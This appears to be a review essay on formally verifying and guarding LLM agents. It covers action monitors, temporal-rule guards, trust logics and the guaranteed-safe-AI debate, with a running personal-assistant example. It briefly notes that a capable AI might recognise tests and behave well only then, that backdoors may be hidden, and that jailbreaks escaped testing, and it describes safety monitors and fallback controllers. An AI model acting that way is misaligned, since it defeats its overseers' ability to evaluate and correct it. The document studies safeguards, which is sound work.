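- A simulated household robot carried out no hazardous instructions in ten categories, whereas without the rules it had carried out up to 79% in the worst category. It also completed slightly fewer safe tasks, 54% instead of 59%.
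- A self-driving system obeyed the law in all eight scenarios in which it had previously broken it.

The checks took a few milliseconds, compared with about 10 to 25 seconds for a typical run of the household and code agents. The rules did well partly because people wrote them for the specific risks in the tests. Rules written by a language model prevented violations in only five of the eight driving scenarios. The model also wrote a rule against pouring liquids that would have stopped the robot from watering a houseplant.

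AgentSpec conditions for an action depend on the agent's current state and the action it plans. Many important rules concern the order of several actions, such as checking a customer's identity before opening an order. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C for rules of this kind. It works as follows:

1. Agent-C keeps a record of every tool call so far, with its inputs and results.
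2. When the language model proposes a new call, Agent-C adds it to the record and translates the record and the rules into a logical formula.
3. A solver determines whether any continuation of the record could satisfy all the rules. If one exists, the call goes ahead.
4. If none exists, Agent-C makes the language model generate a different call. After a limited number of failed attempts, it returns an error and does nothing.

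The third step allows for rules about what must happen later. If Ana's PAIV must send her a receipt after each payment, a payment can go ahead because the receipt can still follow. Kamath and colleagues proved that after every call Agent-C lets through, the record can still be completed in a way that satisfies the rules.

They tested it on 165 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The table shows results for two leading models of the time. *Conformance* means following the company's policy, and *utility* is the share of tasks the agent completed while following it.

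| Model | Conformance alone | With Agent-C | Utility alone | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |

Given the proof, perfect conformance is expected as long as the rules express the policy correctly. The rise in utility is more informative, because a guard could achieve perfect conformance by blocking everything. With open-weight models, average conformance was 38% without a guard, 74% when a second language model judged each action, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison themselves, and AgentSpec's inventors might have achieved better results with it.

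*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, describes Google's VeriGuard. The system generates a policy as program code, proves the code correct before a run, and then uses it as a monitor during the run. The policy must be finite and fixed in advance, so VeriGuard can't protect Ana from a situation the policy doesn't cover.

ProbGuard tries to predict violations. It learns a *Markov chain* from records of earlier runs, i.e. a set of states with a probability for each possible next state. Suppose that Ana's PAIV received a message urging it to pay immediately in 20% of past runs, and that in 40% of those runs it then tried to pay without approval. If it never did so without such a message, the risk at the start of a run is 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%, and it rises to 40% once the message arrives. A monitor set to warn at 30% would alert Ana when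 the message arrived, before the PAIV tried to pay.

Dantas and colleagues report that ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% in household agents, which still completed 80.4% of their tasks. In driving tests, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, without false alarms. *AgentGuard* (2025) proposes a similar method that keeps updating its probabilities while the agent runs.

Prediction loses the main advantage of guarding actions, which is that it works however the language model behaves. The probabilities describe past runs, and they may be wrong after the model is updated or when an attacker tries something new. About a third of the unsafe behaviour also remained with ProbGuard, so it would be a poor substitute for a hard rule on payments, though it could be a useful supplement.

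None of these systems ensures that the agent gets its work done. In one study that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, when most unsafe actions were blocked, agents completed under 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings.

### Several agents at once

SAI is a network, but most of this research concerns one agent at a time. Dantas and colleagues conclude that checks on individual agents miss patterns that arise between them, such as collusion, failures that spread and misplaced delegation of trust. Their review includes two studies that verify multi-agent systems, but both merge the agents into a single state machine and don't use ATL, so they can't express which outcomes a coalition of agents can force.

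Agents that share information can cause harm even when each follows its own rules. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, gives the example of an agent that reads a trip date of 14 June from shared memory and spends several seconds composing a flight booking. In that time, another agent changes the date to 21 June, but the first agent still books the flight for 14 June. Nothing malfunctioned, and a monitor that checked only whether the agent was allowed to book flights would not catch the error.

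Khan calls this *stale generation* and defines three related problems. An agent may choose a tool that has since disappeared from the shared list, act on a plan that another agent has withdrawn, or produce outside effects in the wrong order. Database designers have long known about similar problems, but database transactions are usually brief, while a language model may take seconds or minutes between reading and acting.

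The remedies also come from databases. The system can lock shared information while an agent is using it, or check just before the agent acts whether the information has changed and, if so, make the agent start again. Khan wrote programs that detect all four problems and used an automatic verifier to prove that they report a problem exactly when the formal definition is met. In live tests with three families of language models, a plan was withdrawn in 120 sessions, and the protected system prevented agents from acting on the withdrawn plan in all of them. Checking for changes added about 8% to the text the models processed in one type of task, while locking multiplied it by up to 1.6 with one model and 2.3 with another.

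The proofs assume that a language model always gives the same output for the same input. Some systems enforce this by recording and replaying outputs, but language models in ordinary use don't behave this way, and Khan accepts that the detectors may then miss cases. The share of sessions with stale generation ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the task, but Khan designed the tasks at both extremes to produce those results, so these figures are not estimates of how often stale generation happens in practice.

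PAIVs would also have to bargain, for example over the last space in a car park. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, built a monitor that checks each message between two agents before delivering it. It can reject or repair a message that breaks the rules, such as an offer made out of turn. In 30 trials per condition, agents that followed a set procedure always reached agreement. Agents that negotiated freely reached agreement in about 97% of trials with one language model and 93% with another, a difference of one or two trials. The monitor's clearer benefit was that outcomes varied less.

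A second experiment used a type of auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays an amount set by the other bids. Suppose Ana values the parking space at €5. If she bids €7 and wins against a bid of €6, she pays more than the space is worth to her. If she bids €3, she may lose a space she would have bought for €4. Since her bid determines only whether she wins, she can never gain by misstating her value. One language model bid its exact value in all 30 trials. The other usually bid close to its value but matched it exactly in only one trial.

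The result shows that a theorem about rational agents can imply little about language models. The monitor couldn't have enforced honesty either, because it has access to the bid but not the private value behind it. In another task, three agents had to divide goods fairly, and only 4.2% of trials succeeded. Albayaydh and Zhao report this as a failed experiment, so it is weak evidence about groups of three in general.

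### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for nine main claims in this field, using a scale adapted from medicine. Seven received the lowest rating, "very low", which means that further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. These include the claims based on Agentproof's speed, the perfect conformance of Agent-C and AgentSpec, and ProbGuard's early warnings. Each rests on one or two studies in narrow settings. The other two claims were rated "moderate". One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety test, which supports the case for guards but not for any particular guard.

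The ratings apply only to measurements. Agent-C's method is proven never to let through a call that breaks its encoded rules, so nobody has to repeat an experiment to confirm that. Whether agents with such a guard still complete their tasks, and whether its rules cover the dangers people actually face, are empirical questions on which the evidence is limited.

One person selected the studies for the review, and a later check by three of the authors found 11 eligible studies that it had missed. All three also judged that three of the 38 included studies didn't meet the criteria. These problems make the review less reliable as a survey of the field, but correcting them seems unlikely to change seven very low ratings to high ones.

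### What a guard could do for Ana

None of these experiments involved PAIVs or gossip learning, but the methods suit some of SAI's promises well, probably continued human control most of all. A framework could enforce the rule that no model leaves Ana's phone after she presses "stop", and a proof like Moon and Varshney's would cover everything her PAIV might try through that framework. A monitor's record of actions would also help with accountability, since someone could use it to trace which agent sent a bad forecast.

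Rules on actions protect privacy only partly. A rule can forbid the PAIV from sending Ana's trip log, but it can't be used to determine whether Ben could work out her address from a model that she is allowed to send. Eventual benefit and resistance to compromised agents depend on what many PAIVs do together, and a network can produce a bad result even if every agent in it obeys its own rules.

Guards on actions also don't cover what an agent says to people. Moon and Varshney explicitly exclude truthfulness and deception. One of Fang's templates forbids deceptive answers, but it is useful only if something else has already labelled an answer as deceptive, which is the difficult part.

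This gap affects even the simple rule about parking. Suppose Ana's PAIV tells her that a car park charges €3 a day when it charges €3 an hour. She approves, the PAIV pays, and the monitor correctly finds that the payment followed an approval. A designer could have the framework itself display the price and terms, taken directly from the car park's system. But Ana would still depend on the language model's claim that this was the best place to park.

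## The dispute over whether a proof can guarantee real-world behaviour

A guard can control Ana's payments because every payment passes through the framework, but no framework controls the traffic, prices and other drivers that determine whether a car park is worth the money. Some AI safety researchers want mathematical guarantees about real-world outcomes like this too, while sceptics doubt that anyone can provide them. Both sides have argued mainly about very capable AI systems, biology laboratories and power grids, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to a network of people and PAIVs.

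### The case for guarantees

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the broadest version of the case. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
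- a *verifier*, which supplies checkable evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model.

For Ana's PAIV, the world model would describe the city's roads, its drivers and their PAIVs. The specification might allow at most a 1% chance that the PAIV's advice makes her 20 minutes late. The verifier would have to show that the PAIV meets this limit, either with a proof or with weaker evidence, such as an estimate that becomes more reliable with more computing time.

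The world model is the most demanding component. The published checks of SAI described only the agents, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to be conservative where those effects are uncertain.

They mainly argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a dangerous system. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. A developer could also hide a backdoor that testers have no practical way to find, and a capable AI might recognise a test and behave well only there. Even a long record of success applies only under similar conditions. A self-driving car may cover a million miles safely, but that record would be weaker evidence of safety if human drivers then became more aggressive around such cars. The example also poses a problem for world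 models, which would have to predict the same change in the drivers.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) went further and called mathematical proof the only path to controllable AI of human-level generality. It builds on *proof-carrying code*, an idea from the 1990s in which a program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one takes little computation, so users don't have to trust the program's author, even if the author is a hostile AI. Ana's phone could reject any update to her PAIV that came without a proof that the new version never sends out her trip log.

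Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this to physical devices through *provable contracts*, in which secure hardware lets a drone or a laboratory machine act only after checking that the action obeys formal rules. They also claim, much more boldly, that "physical, digital, and social systems can be precisely modeled". In their scheme, AI would discover useful methods, and developers would turn these into ordinary code with proofs. Most powerful programs would therefore not be neural networks, whose workings they consider too messy to verify easily. A simple traffic predictor might still work after that conversion, but a PAIV that runs on a large language model probably would not.

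### The sceptics' case

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) starts from the premise that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. They proved nothing about the parachute, the weather or the computer's transistors. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would leave the other 80% in place.

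Researchers would need accurate world models and accurate initial data to guarantee physical outcomes, and Dickson thinks both are a long way off. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes of a specially simplified cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Google scientists needed years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

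Dickson's misinformation example is closer to social AI. A chatbot's developer can't know whether a user will post an answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, so it isn't clear whose minds a world model should include. Misinformation is also hard to specify, because even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context. Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of an AI system's behaviour over short periods.

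In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues that there are substantial gaps between the properties developers want, the specification they write, the implementation they build and the reality they release it into. A world model doesn't close the last gap, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality well enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong and why.

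A proof can also remain valid but stop describing the world. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. For social AI, a smaller change could be enough, such as a road closure or a popular new app that changes when people drive.

Some of Dickson's examples attack a stronger claim than the one his opponents now defend. Omohundro wrote that he and Tegmark wanted synthesis machines that make only the sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board, and that they never proposed software that works out which DNA is safe for humans. The approved list is much more realistic, but their paper reads differently, since it describes design software that would withhold any design not "provably safe for humans". The narrower version also leaves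 the board to judge which sequences are safe, so the proof would show only that the machine sticks to the list.

### Whether the replies work for a network of people

Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, answers the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She accepts that every guarantee is relative to a world model, but says the model needs to be *sound* rather than exact. A model is sound if all its claims are true, even if it leaves much unspecified. It might include only the claim that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, which can be true even if no one knows the temperature or the complete starting conditions.

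Suppose a world model puts Ana's drive to work at between 20 and 60 minutes. If she leaves at 8:00, her PAIV can guarantee that she arrives by 9:00 without predicting the traffic. If a water main bursts and the drive takes two hours, the guarantee fails. The designers can make it sound again by widening the range to include such days, but Ana would then have to leave at 7:00 every morning. Making a guarantee more reliable in this way can make it too cautious to be useful.

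A network adds a further problem, because people who follow the PAIVs' advice change the travel times the PAIVs are predicting. If thousands of PAIVs send their users down the same side street, the drive may take longer than it ever did before PAIVs existed. A predicted range based on old traffic records would then be wrong.

The conservative approach works much better for modelling the messages other agents send. A formal model can allow Ben's PAIV to send any message at any time, just as Moon and Varshney allowed their language model to return any action. This suits claims that Ana's PAIV can make true by itself, such as that it never sends out her trip log, but it doesn't help with claims that need Ben's cooperation, including most of the promised benefits of sharing models.

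It also doesn't help much with Ana's own mind. One reader asked Ammann how anyone could produce a sound approximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that people are safe from manipulation if an AI sends them fewer than some number of bits of information, but admitted that nobody knows the right number. A related idea in Ammann's essay is to accept an AI's answer only with a proof that no other answer is correct. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so it would have almost no room to hide a message. But there is rarely a single correct driving route, and a PAIV that explained its choices would exceed any very small limit on the information it could send.

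Ammann considers the approach unpromising for safe chatbots, and less suitable where outcomes depend on the actions of individual people, unless something like the law of large numbers smooths these out. This concession covers a large part of SAI. City traffic might be an exception, since one driver's choice hardly affects the total. But averages are predictable only if people choose more or less independently, and PAIVs that learn from one another may lead their users to make the same mistake at the same time.

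A second reply concerns probability. Dickson complained that advocates promise a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, answered that the approach aims at a quantified risk and that the specification itself can contain probabilities. Ammann adds that a proven upper limit on a probability is stronger than an estimate. Both points are right, but the limit still depends on the world model. Let *p* be the proven limit on the probability of harm if the world model is sound, and *q* the probability that it is not. Then:

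> probability of harm ≤ *p* + *q*

If *p* is 0.1% and *q* is 5%, the overall limit is 5.1%, and a better proof could lower it only to about 5%. Engineers can estimate *q* for a bridge or an electrical grid from long experience, but for a new kind of network in which people and agents adapt to one another, any value would be close to a guess.

Ammann's third reply is to monitor the assumptions while the system runs. Unlike the monitors that check an agent's actions against rules, this kind compares incoming observations with the world model and switches to a cautious backup when they no longer match. One version, the *black-box simplex architecture*, works like this:

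1. An advanced controller runs the system, while a simpler and more trustworthy one stands by.
2. Before each step, the system checks whether the simple controller could still bring it back to safety afterwards.
3. If the next few steps would make recovery impossible, the simple controller takes over.

The verifier then has to check only a few steps ahead, which answers part of Dickson's complaint about short periods. Ana's PAIV could do the same by keeping a copy of her last good traffic model, comparing new predictions with her actual journeys, and going back to the copy if the predictions got worse. A forged model from Ben might then give her bad predictions for a few mornings, but not for the whole year.

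Hatfield-Dodds objected in the discussion that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This seems unfair, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks the condition. Monitoring has more practical limits in a network. Some harms are irreversible. Once a model that reveals Ana's address has reached Ben, no backup can recall it. A backup that is safe for one PAIV may also be unsafe for thousands, for instance if they all detect unusual traffic at 8:15 and direct everyone to the ring road.

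Dickson's last challenge is that even if Ana has a correct proof about some PAIV software, she can't see whether Ben's phone is running it. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication, supported by tamper-resistant hardware. That could work for phones whose makers cooperate, but then Ana has to trust the makers. For security properties, it is safer to check what Ana's PAIV can force no matter what software Ben's phone runs.

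### Where Safeguarded AI stands

The most prominent attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a British programme that the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs with £59 million. It began in 2024 with a plan to deploy AI under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy and supply chains. Its organisers hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a verified "gatekeeper".

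That plan has changed considerably. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had dropped a phase on specialised machine learning because ordinary frontier models would probably soon have the required abilities. It moved the £18 million set aside for that work to software tools for AI-assisted modelling and proof. It then cancelled its planned second call for projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new projects, which share £22 million, on subjects from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

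Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a revised thesis in May 2026. She says in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme still aims to move to physical systems as its tools mature, but it ends in late 2027.

ARIA attributes its new focus to the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, so the change is not a victory for the sceptics. However, the new focus is on an area where the two sides agree. Dickson recommends more verification of code, and Hatfield-Dodds is "broadly a fan" of using AI to write verified software. A demonstration that could settle the disagreement, such as a physical system with a guarantee that holds through years of use, is now further away. Building the models for one early project, on medicine supply chains, took interviews with more than 80 professionals, even though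 the people in those supply chains follow established procedures.

### AI-written proofs of software

Formal verification of real software used to take experts years. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of code and a proof that they do exactly what its specification requires. In a programme at the American defence agency DARPA, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by hired hackers, even on a helicopter with people aboard.

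Such proofs have since become much faster to produce. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes using a language model to produce a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in roughly 96 hours. A comparable proof had taken several months by hand. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the company's model Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days.

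The largest result for software came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification firm, in which Claude wrote security proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The proofs are about the compiled code, which is the machine instructions that a processor runs. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by *fuzzing*, which means feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether they crash. Each fuzz test enters the library at a particular point and calls particular functions.

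According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации* (2026), the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof for Rocq, a program that checks proofs mechanically. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, in a formal model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, the compiled program exits normally from each of 239 entry points for every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

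The proof covers far more than testing could. There are more than 2 to the power 500 million possible inputs of that size, and no fuzzer could try a noticeable fraction of them. Trying to prove the property also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads structured text files. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data, which can let an attacker take control.

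The proofs don't cover any library functions that none of the 239 entry points reach. They also apply only to code compiled for RISC-V, but most phones use ARM processors and would run different machine code that needs its own proofs. And a program can exit normally with a wrong answer. In one case, Claude proved something stronger, that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib conforms to its published standard. This was possible because engineers had written down decades ago what zlib should do. No such standard exists for a good traffic prediction or a trustworthy PAIV.

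Work on secure messaging would be even more relevant to SAI. Lean FRO (2026), which develops the proof software Lean, describes a joint project with the messaging service Signal and Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation to verify both the Signal protocol and the code that implements it. If PAIVs exchanged models over a channel with proven encryption and authentication, the man in the middle from the SAI studies could no longer pass off Ana's model as someone else's, though it could still block messages. Such a channel would not stop the impersonator, because a compromised PAIV would send its bad models through it like any other PAIV.

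### The choice of model and specification

Both sides of the dispute expected proofs to become easier to produce. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that the two really hard steps were writing code to a specification and proving it correct, and their optimism about the second now looks well founded. Dickson also thought AI would help with proofs, but argued that modelling and specification were the greater obstacles. The results of 2026 don't refute his argument, since most of them concern software, where the object being modelled is already formal.

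Verification engineers have reached a similar conclusion. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, formal models and assumptions. They welcome AI as a way to find bugs. But when a language model writes the formal model, the specification and the proof, and nobody reviews the formal model or the specification, a valid proof may have little to do with the program.

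One example comes from the SysMoBench benchmark. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several computers using a method called Raft. Claude returned essentially the textbook description of Raft, which passed every check but had little to do with how Etcd works. In a model of another program, votes accumulated in a set, while the real code overwrote old votes with new ones. Formal models written by leading language models scored near 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the actual code. Specifications can also be wrong in ways that checks don't reveal.

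People also made this kind of mistake in the published checks of SAI, which included a PAIV that could train properly only if it had gathered no data. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into a formal model by fixed, well-tested rules, so that correcting one faulty rule corrects every model that used it. A precaution that takes less work is to run the formal model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results. Either method would clearly improve on formal models of PAIVs written by hand. Neither can be used for Ana or Ben, because people have no source code to translate.

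Making proofs easier to produce could still change which proofs about SAI are worth attempting. The model checkers ran out of memory at about ten PAIVs because they had to go through the system's states. A proof by general reasoning doesn't list states, and language models can now write very long proofs. The undecidability results don't rule out this approach, since designers need a proof for only one system.

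### Proofs about code and proofs about conduct

How much a proof can guarantee depends on how far the claim reaches beyond the software:

| Claim | What the formal model must describe |
|---|---|
| No file under 64 MB crashes Ana's PAIV | Her PAIV's compiled code, the processor and the operating system |
| Ana's PAIV merges models exactly as the protocol requires | The same, plus the protocol |
| Ana's PAIV predicts traffic better after merging Ben's model | All of the above, plus the roads, both drivers' journeys and whatever Ben's PAIV sends |
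| Ben trains his PAIV only on journeys he really made | Ben |

AI proof-writing has made the first claim practical to prove, and the second is feasible to prove wherever someone has written the protocol down precisely. Both proofs would be worth having, because an attacker who can crash or take over PAIVs can defeat every other safeguard. The third claim needs evidence about traffic and learning that proofs about code cannot supply.

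Making proofs easier to produce would not establish the last claim, because proofs about the software do not show that its input data is true. Suppose Ben wants less traffic on his street and feeds his PAIV invented journeys that make the street look permanently jammed. His PAIV correctly learns from them and encrypts the result, and Ana's PAIV merges it without a memory error. Ana's PAIV then steers her away from an empty road, even though every theorem about the software still holds.

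## Whether trust can be written as a formula

Ana's PAIV would be less exposed to Ben's invented journeys if it tracked how far to trust him and acted on that. Logicians have written trust into formulas that a program can check, but they disagree about what "trust" should mean. The main proposals are a score computed from ratings, a basic relation between agents, a belief about what another agent can and will do, and a verified ability.

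### Trust as a score

Many peer-to-peer networks already represent trust as a number. After an exchange, each participant can rate the other, and a formula combines these ratings with recommendations from third parties. *A Formal Framework for Modeling Trust and Reputation in Collective Adaptive Systems* (Aldini, 2016) uses formal models that record every rating to describe such networks. In these models, an agent sends certain requests only to partners whose trust score reaches the agent's threshold.

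The designer chooses the scoring rule. One of Aldini's examples, from a scheme for clubs of peers, sets trust to 1 − λᵖ⁻ⁿ after *p* good and *n* bad experiences, or to 0 if *p* is not larger than *n*. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, and trust grows more slowly when λ is higher. Suppose Ana's PAIV uses this rule with λ = 0.8 and a threshold of 0.7. After ten good exchanges, Ben's score is 0.89. If his PAIV then sends only bad models, the score is still 0.74 after four, so Ana's PAIV accepts a fifth before the score drops to 0.67. This assumes that Ana's PAIV recognises each bad model, because any it counts as good would raise Ben's score.

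Aldini's trust temporal logic has atomic statements such as *t* ≥ *k*, meaning that one agent's computed trust in another is at least *k*. In CTL notation, a user could check EF(*t*_Ana,Carla < 0.7), which means "Ana's computed trust in Carla's PAIV can at some point fall below 0.7". If Carla's PAIV is honest in the formal model and the others can post false ratings, any path on which this happens is a successful smear campaign. A checker could look in the same way for false praise, one attacker with many identities, and a cheat who rejoins under a new name.

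The 2016 paper explains how to set up such checks but doesn't report any. Ratings can also accumulate without limit, so a user would have to cap them to keep the formal model finite. Even so, this is probably the easiest kind of trust to verify in SAI, because a PAIV can follow a numerical rule. The checker verifies how the score behaves, but whether a high score means a good model depends on the ratings.

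### Trust as a relation between agents

Other researchers make trust a basic operator of the logic, as MCMAS does with knowledge. A formula such as T(Ana, Ben, *good*) then means "Ana's PAIV trusts Ben's to bring about good predictions". Some versions add a precondition, for example that Ben's PAIV has already shared its model.

*Formalizing Group and Propagated Trust in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Drawel, Bentahar and colleagues, extends this to groups with a branching-time logic called BT. BT has operators for three kinds of trust. In *everyone trust*, each member of a group trusts an agent. *Distributed trust* belongs to the group as a whole, and *propagated trust* passes through intermediaries. Gossip learning depends heavily on propagated trust, because a model that reaches Ana may have passed through dozens of PAIVs she has never dealt with.

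Scoring trust allows it to weaken as it passes from one agent to the next, which an all-or-nothing logic doesn't. In another of Aldini's example formulas, if Ana's PAIV trusts Carla's at 0.5 and Carla's trusts Ben's at 0.9, then Ana's trusts Ben's at 1 − (1 − 0.9)^0.5, or about 0.68. Drawel and Bentahar have since studied degrees of trust too, over time in Drawel, Bentahar and Qu's *Computationally Grounded Quantitative Trust with Time* and within groups in Bentahar, Drawel and Sadiki's *Quantitative Group Trust*.

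Checking these logics takes fairly little computation. Drawel and colleagues use a reduction, which translates the problem into one with a known solution. Their longer treatment, *Formal verification of group and propagated trust in multi-agent systems* (Drawel, Bentahar and colleagues, 2022), applies model checking to trust between groups and other agents. *Model checking combined trust and commitments in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) adds promises between agents and extends MCMAS to handle them. With promises added, the complexity remains PSPACE-complete for systems described component by component.

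Checking a trust formula takes little computation because the user builds the trust relation into the description of the agents, and the checker works out what follows from it. If the description includes Ana's PAIV trusting Ben's, the formula is true even if Ben invents journeys.

### Trust as a belief

Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik try to derive trust from what an agent has seen. Their *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2019) introduces the logic PRTL\*, in which agents have goals and intentions that others can't observe and hold beliefs with probabilities attached. It distinguishes two kinds of trust:

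- *Competence trust* is the belief that another agent is able to do something. The calculation assumes the most helpful intention that the other agent is allowed to adopt.
- *Disposition trust* is the belief that the other agent is willing. The calculation assumes the least helpful intention that the other agent might really adopt.

In both cases, the result is an average over the situations the truster considers possible, weighted by how likely they seem. In slightly simplified notation, DT_Ana,PAIV(F *arrived*) ≥ 0.9 means "Ana trusts her PAIV to be willing to get her to her destination, to a degree of at least 0.9".

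The two can differ widely. In the paper's main example, Alice invests $10 with Bob, who can share the proceeds or keep them. She thinks he is equally likely to be a long-term investor, who would share, or an opportunist, who would not. Her competence trust is 1 because Bob is able to share in either case, so in this sense she fully trusts him even though he may keep the proceeds. Her disposition trust is 1/2. Her plain belief that he will share is only 3/8, because she underestimates how often long-term investors share.

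Disposition trust also depends on Bob's real range of intentions, which Alice can't see. Huang and colleagues concede that using her expectations instead might be more natural.

### A worked example

Suppose Ana's PAIV finds a good route on 90% of days if it is well trained, and on 30% if it is badly trained. Ana can't tell which it is, but starts out two-thirds confident that it is well trained. She relies on it only when B_Ana(*trained*) > 0.7, meaning that she believes with a probability above 0.7 that it is well trained. All these numbers come from the investment example, where Bob shares only if he is sufficiently confident about Alice.

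After one good route, Bayes' rule gives Ana a new belief of

> (2/3 × 0.9) / (2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3) = 0.6 / 0.7 = 6/7, or about 0.86.

| Routes so far | Belief that the PAIV is well trained | Expected chance that the next route is good | Does Ana rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.67 | 0.70 | No |
| good | 0.86 | 0.81 | Yes |
| good, good | 0.95 | 0.87 | Yes |
| good, good, bad | 0.72 | 0.73 | Yes |
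| good, good, bad, bad | 0.27 | 0.46 | No |

Suppose the PAIV is in fact badly trained. There is still a 30% chance that its first route is good. If so, Ana's belief rises to 0.86, the formula becomes true, and she starts relying on a PAIV that fails on seven days out of ten. The checker's result is still correct, because the formula is about what Ana believes. The same happens in the investment example, where Bob is 6/7 sure that Alice is an active investor even on the path where she isn't.

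Ana's starting belief matters just as much. If only 10% of such PAIVs are well trained, 25% of users who have seen one good route have a well-trained one, but Ana would still be 86% confident that hers is. More journeys would usually correct her if she can tell good routes from bad ones, which is hard when she never drives the alternative.

PRTL\* is too expressive to check in general. A growing history can produce an unlimited number of different beliefs, and Huang and colleagues proved the general problem undecidable. They also found restricted versions that an algorithm can decide. One allows only formulas about a fixed number of steps, such as "after Ana's next three drives, her belief will exceed 0.7", and can be checked in at most exponential time.

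Another version can be checked in polynomial time and might be more useful for security. It covers formulas of the form "whenever this becomes true, the agent will, with at least a given probability, eventually be certain of it", for facts that stay true once they become true. A designer could use it to check whether Ana would find out about a permanent takeover of Ben's PAIV. In 2019, however, no model checker had been built for any of these versions, though one was planned.

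### Trust as verified ability

*Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B* (Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah, 2023) defines *actual trust* by the present situation, because a van with a good delivery record still can't make a delivery if its battery is flat. One agent trusts another with a task only if it can verify that the other is able to do the task and has committed to it.

In Event-B, engineers start from an abstract description and add detail in stages, proving that each stage is consistent with the last. Here the stages add ability, then the truster's knowledge of that ability, then commitment. One of the two properties proved is that for every truster and every task, there is some group that can do the task, has committed to it, and is known and trusted by the truster. The other is that no agent trusts itself. Event-B's toolset, Rodin, found the proofs automatically, and they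 don't depend on the number of agents.

As printed, though, the description allows no new trust relationships to form. The final version of the step that creates a relationship requires a commitment to be recorded first, but commitments are recorded only for relationships that already exist. This is probably a slip in a simplified example, and the proofs can still succeed because a step that changes nothing can't break a property.

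The description also takes each agent's abilities as given. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah suggest a link with ATL, which could calculate those abilities. *Formal Specification of Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems* (Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea of trust as an agent's capacity to deliver. This definition comes closest to trustworthiness, because under it Ana can't "trust" a PAIV that is unable to do the job. But a PAIV that is able to do the job and has a recorded commitment may still fail to use the strategy that would work.

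It is also the furthest from trust as an attitude. *A Logic of Knowledge and Justifications, with an Application to Computational Trust* (Genco, 2024) analyses trust as knowledge that there is evidence for a program's trustworthiness. Its logic allows for people who trust software from an official website but distrust a pirated copy with identical code. Genco also notes that a mathematical proof may have no effect on people's trust unless they can access and understand it. A complete proof about Ana's PAIV might therefore leave her attitude to it unchanged.

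### Which promises can be written down

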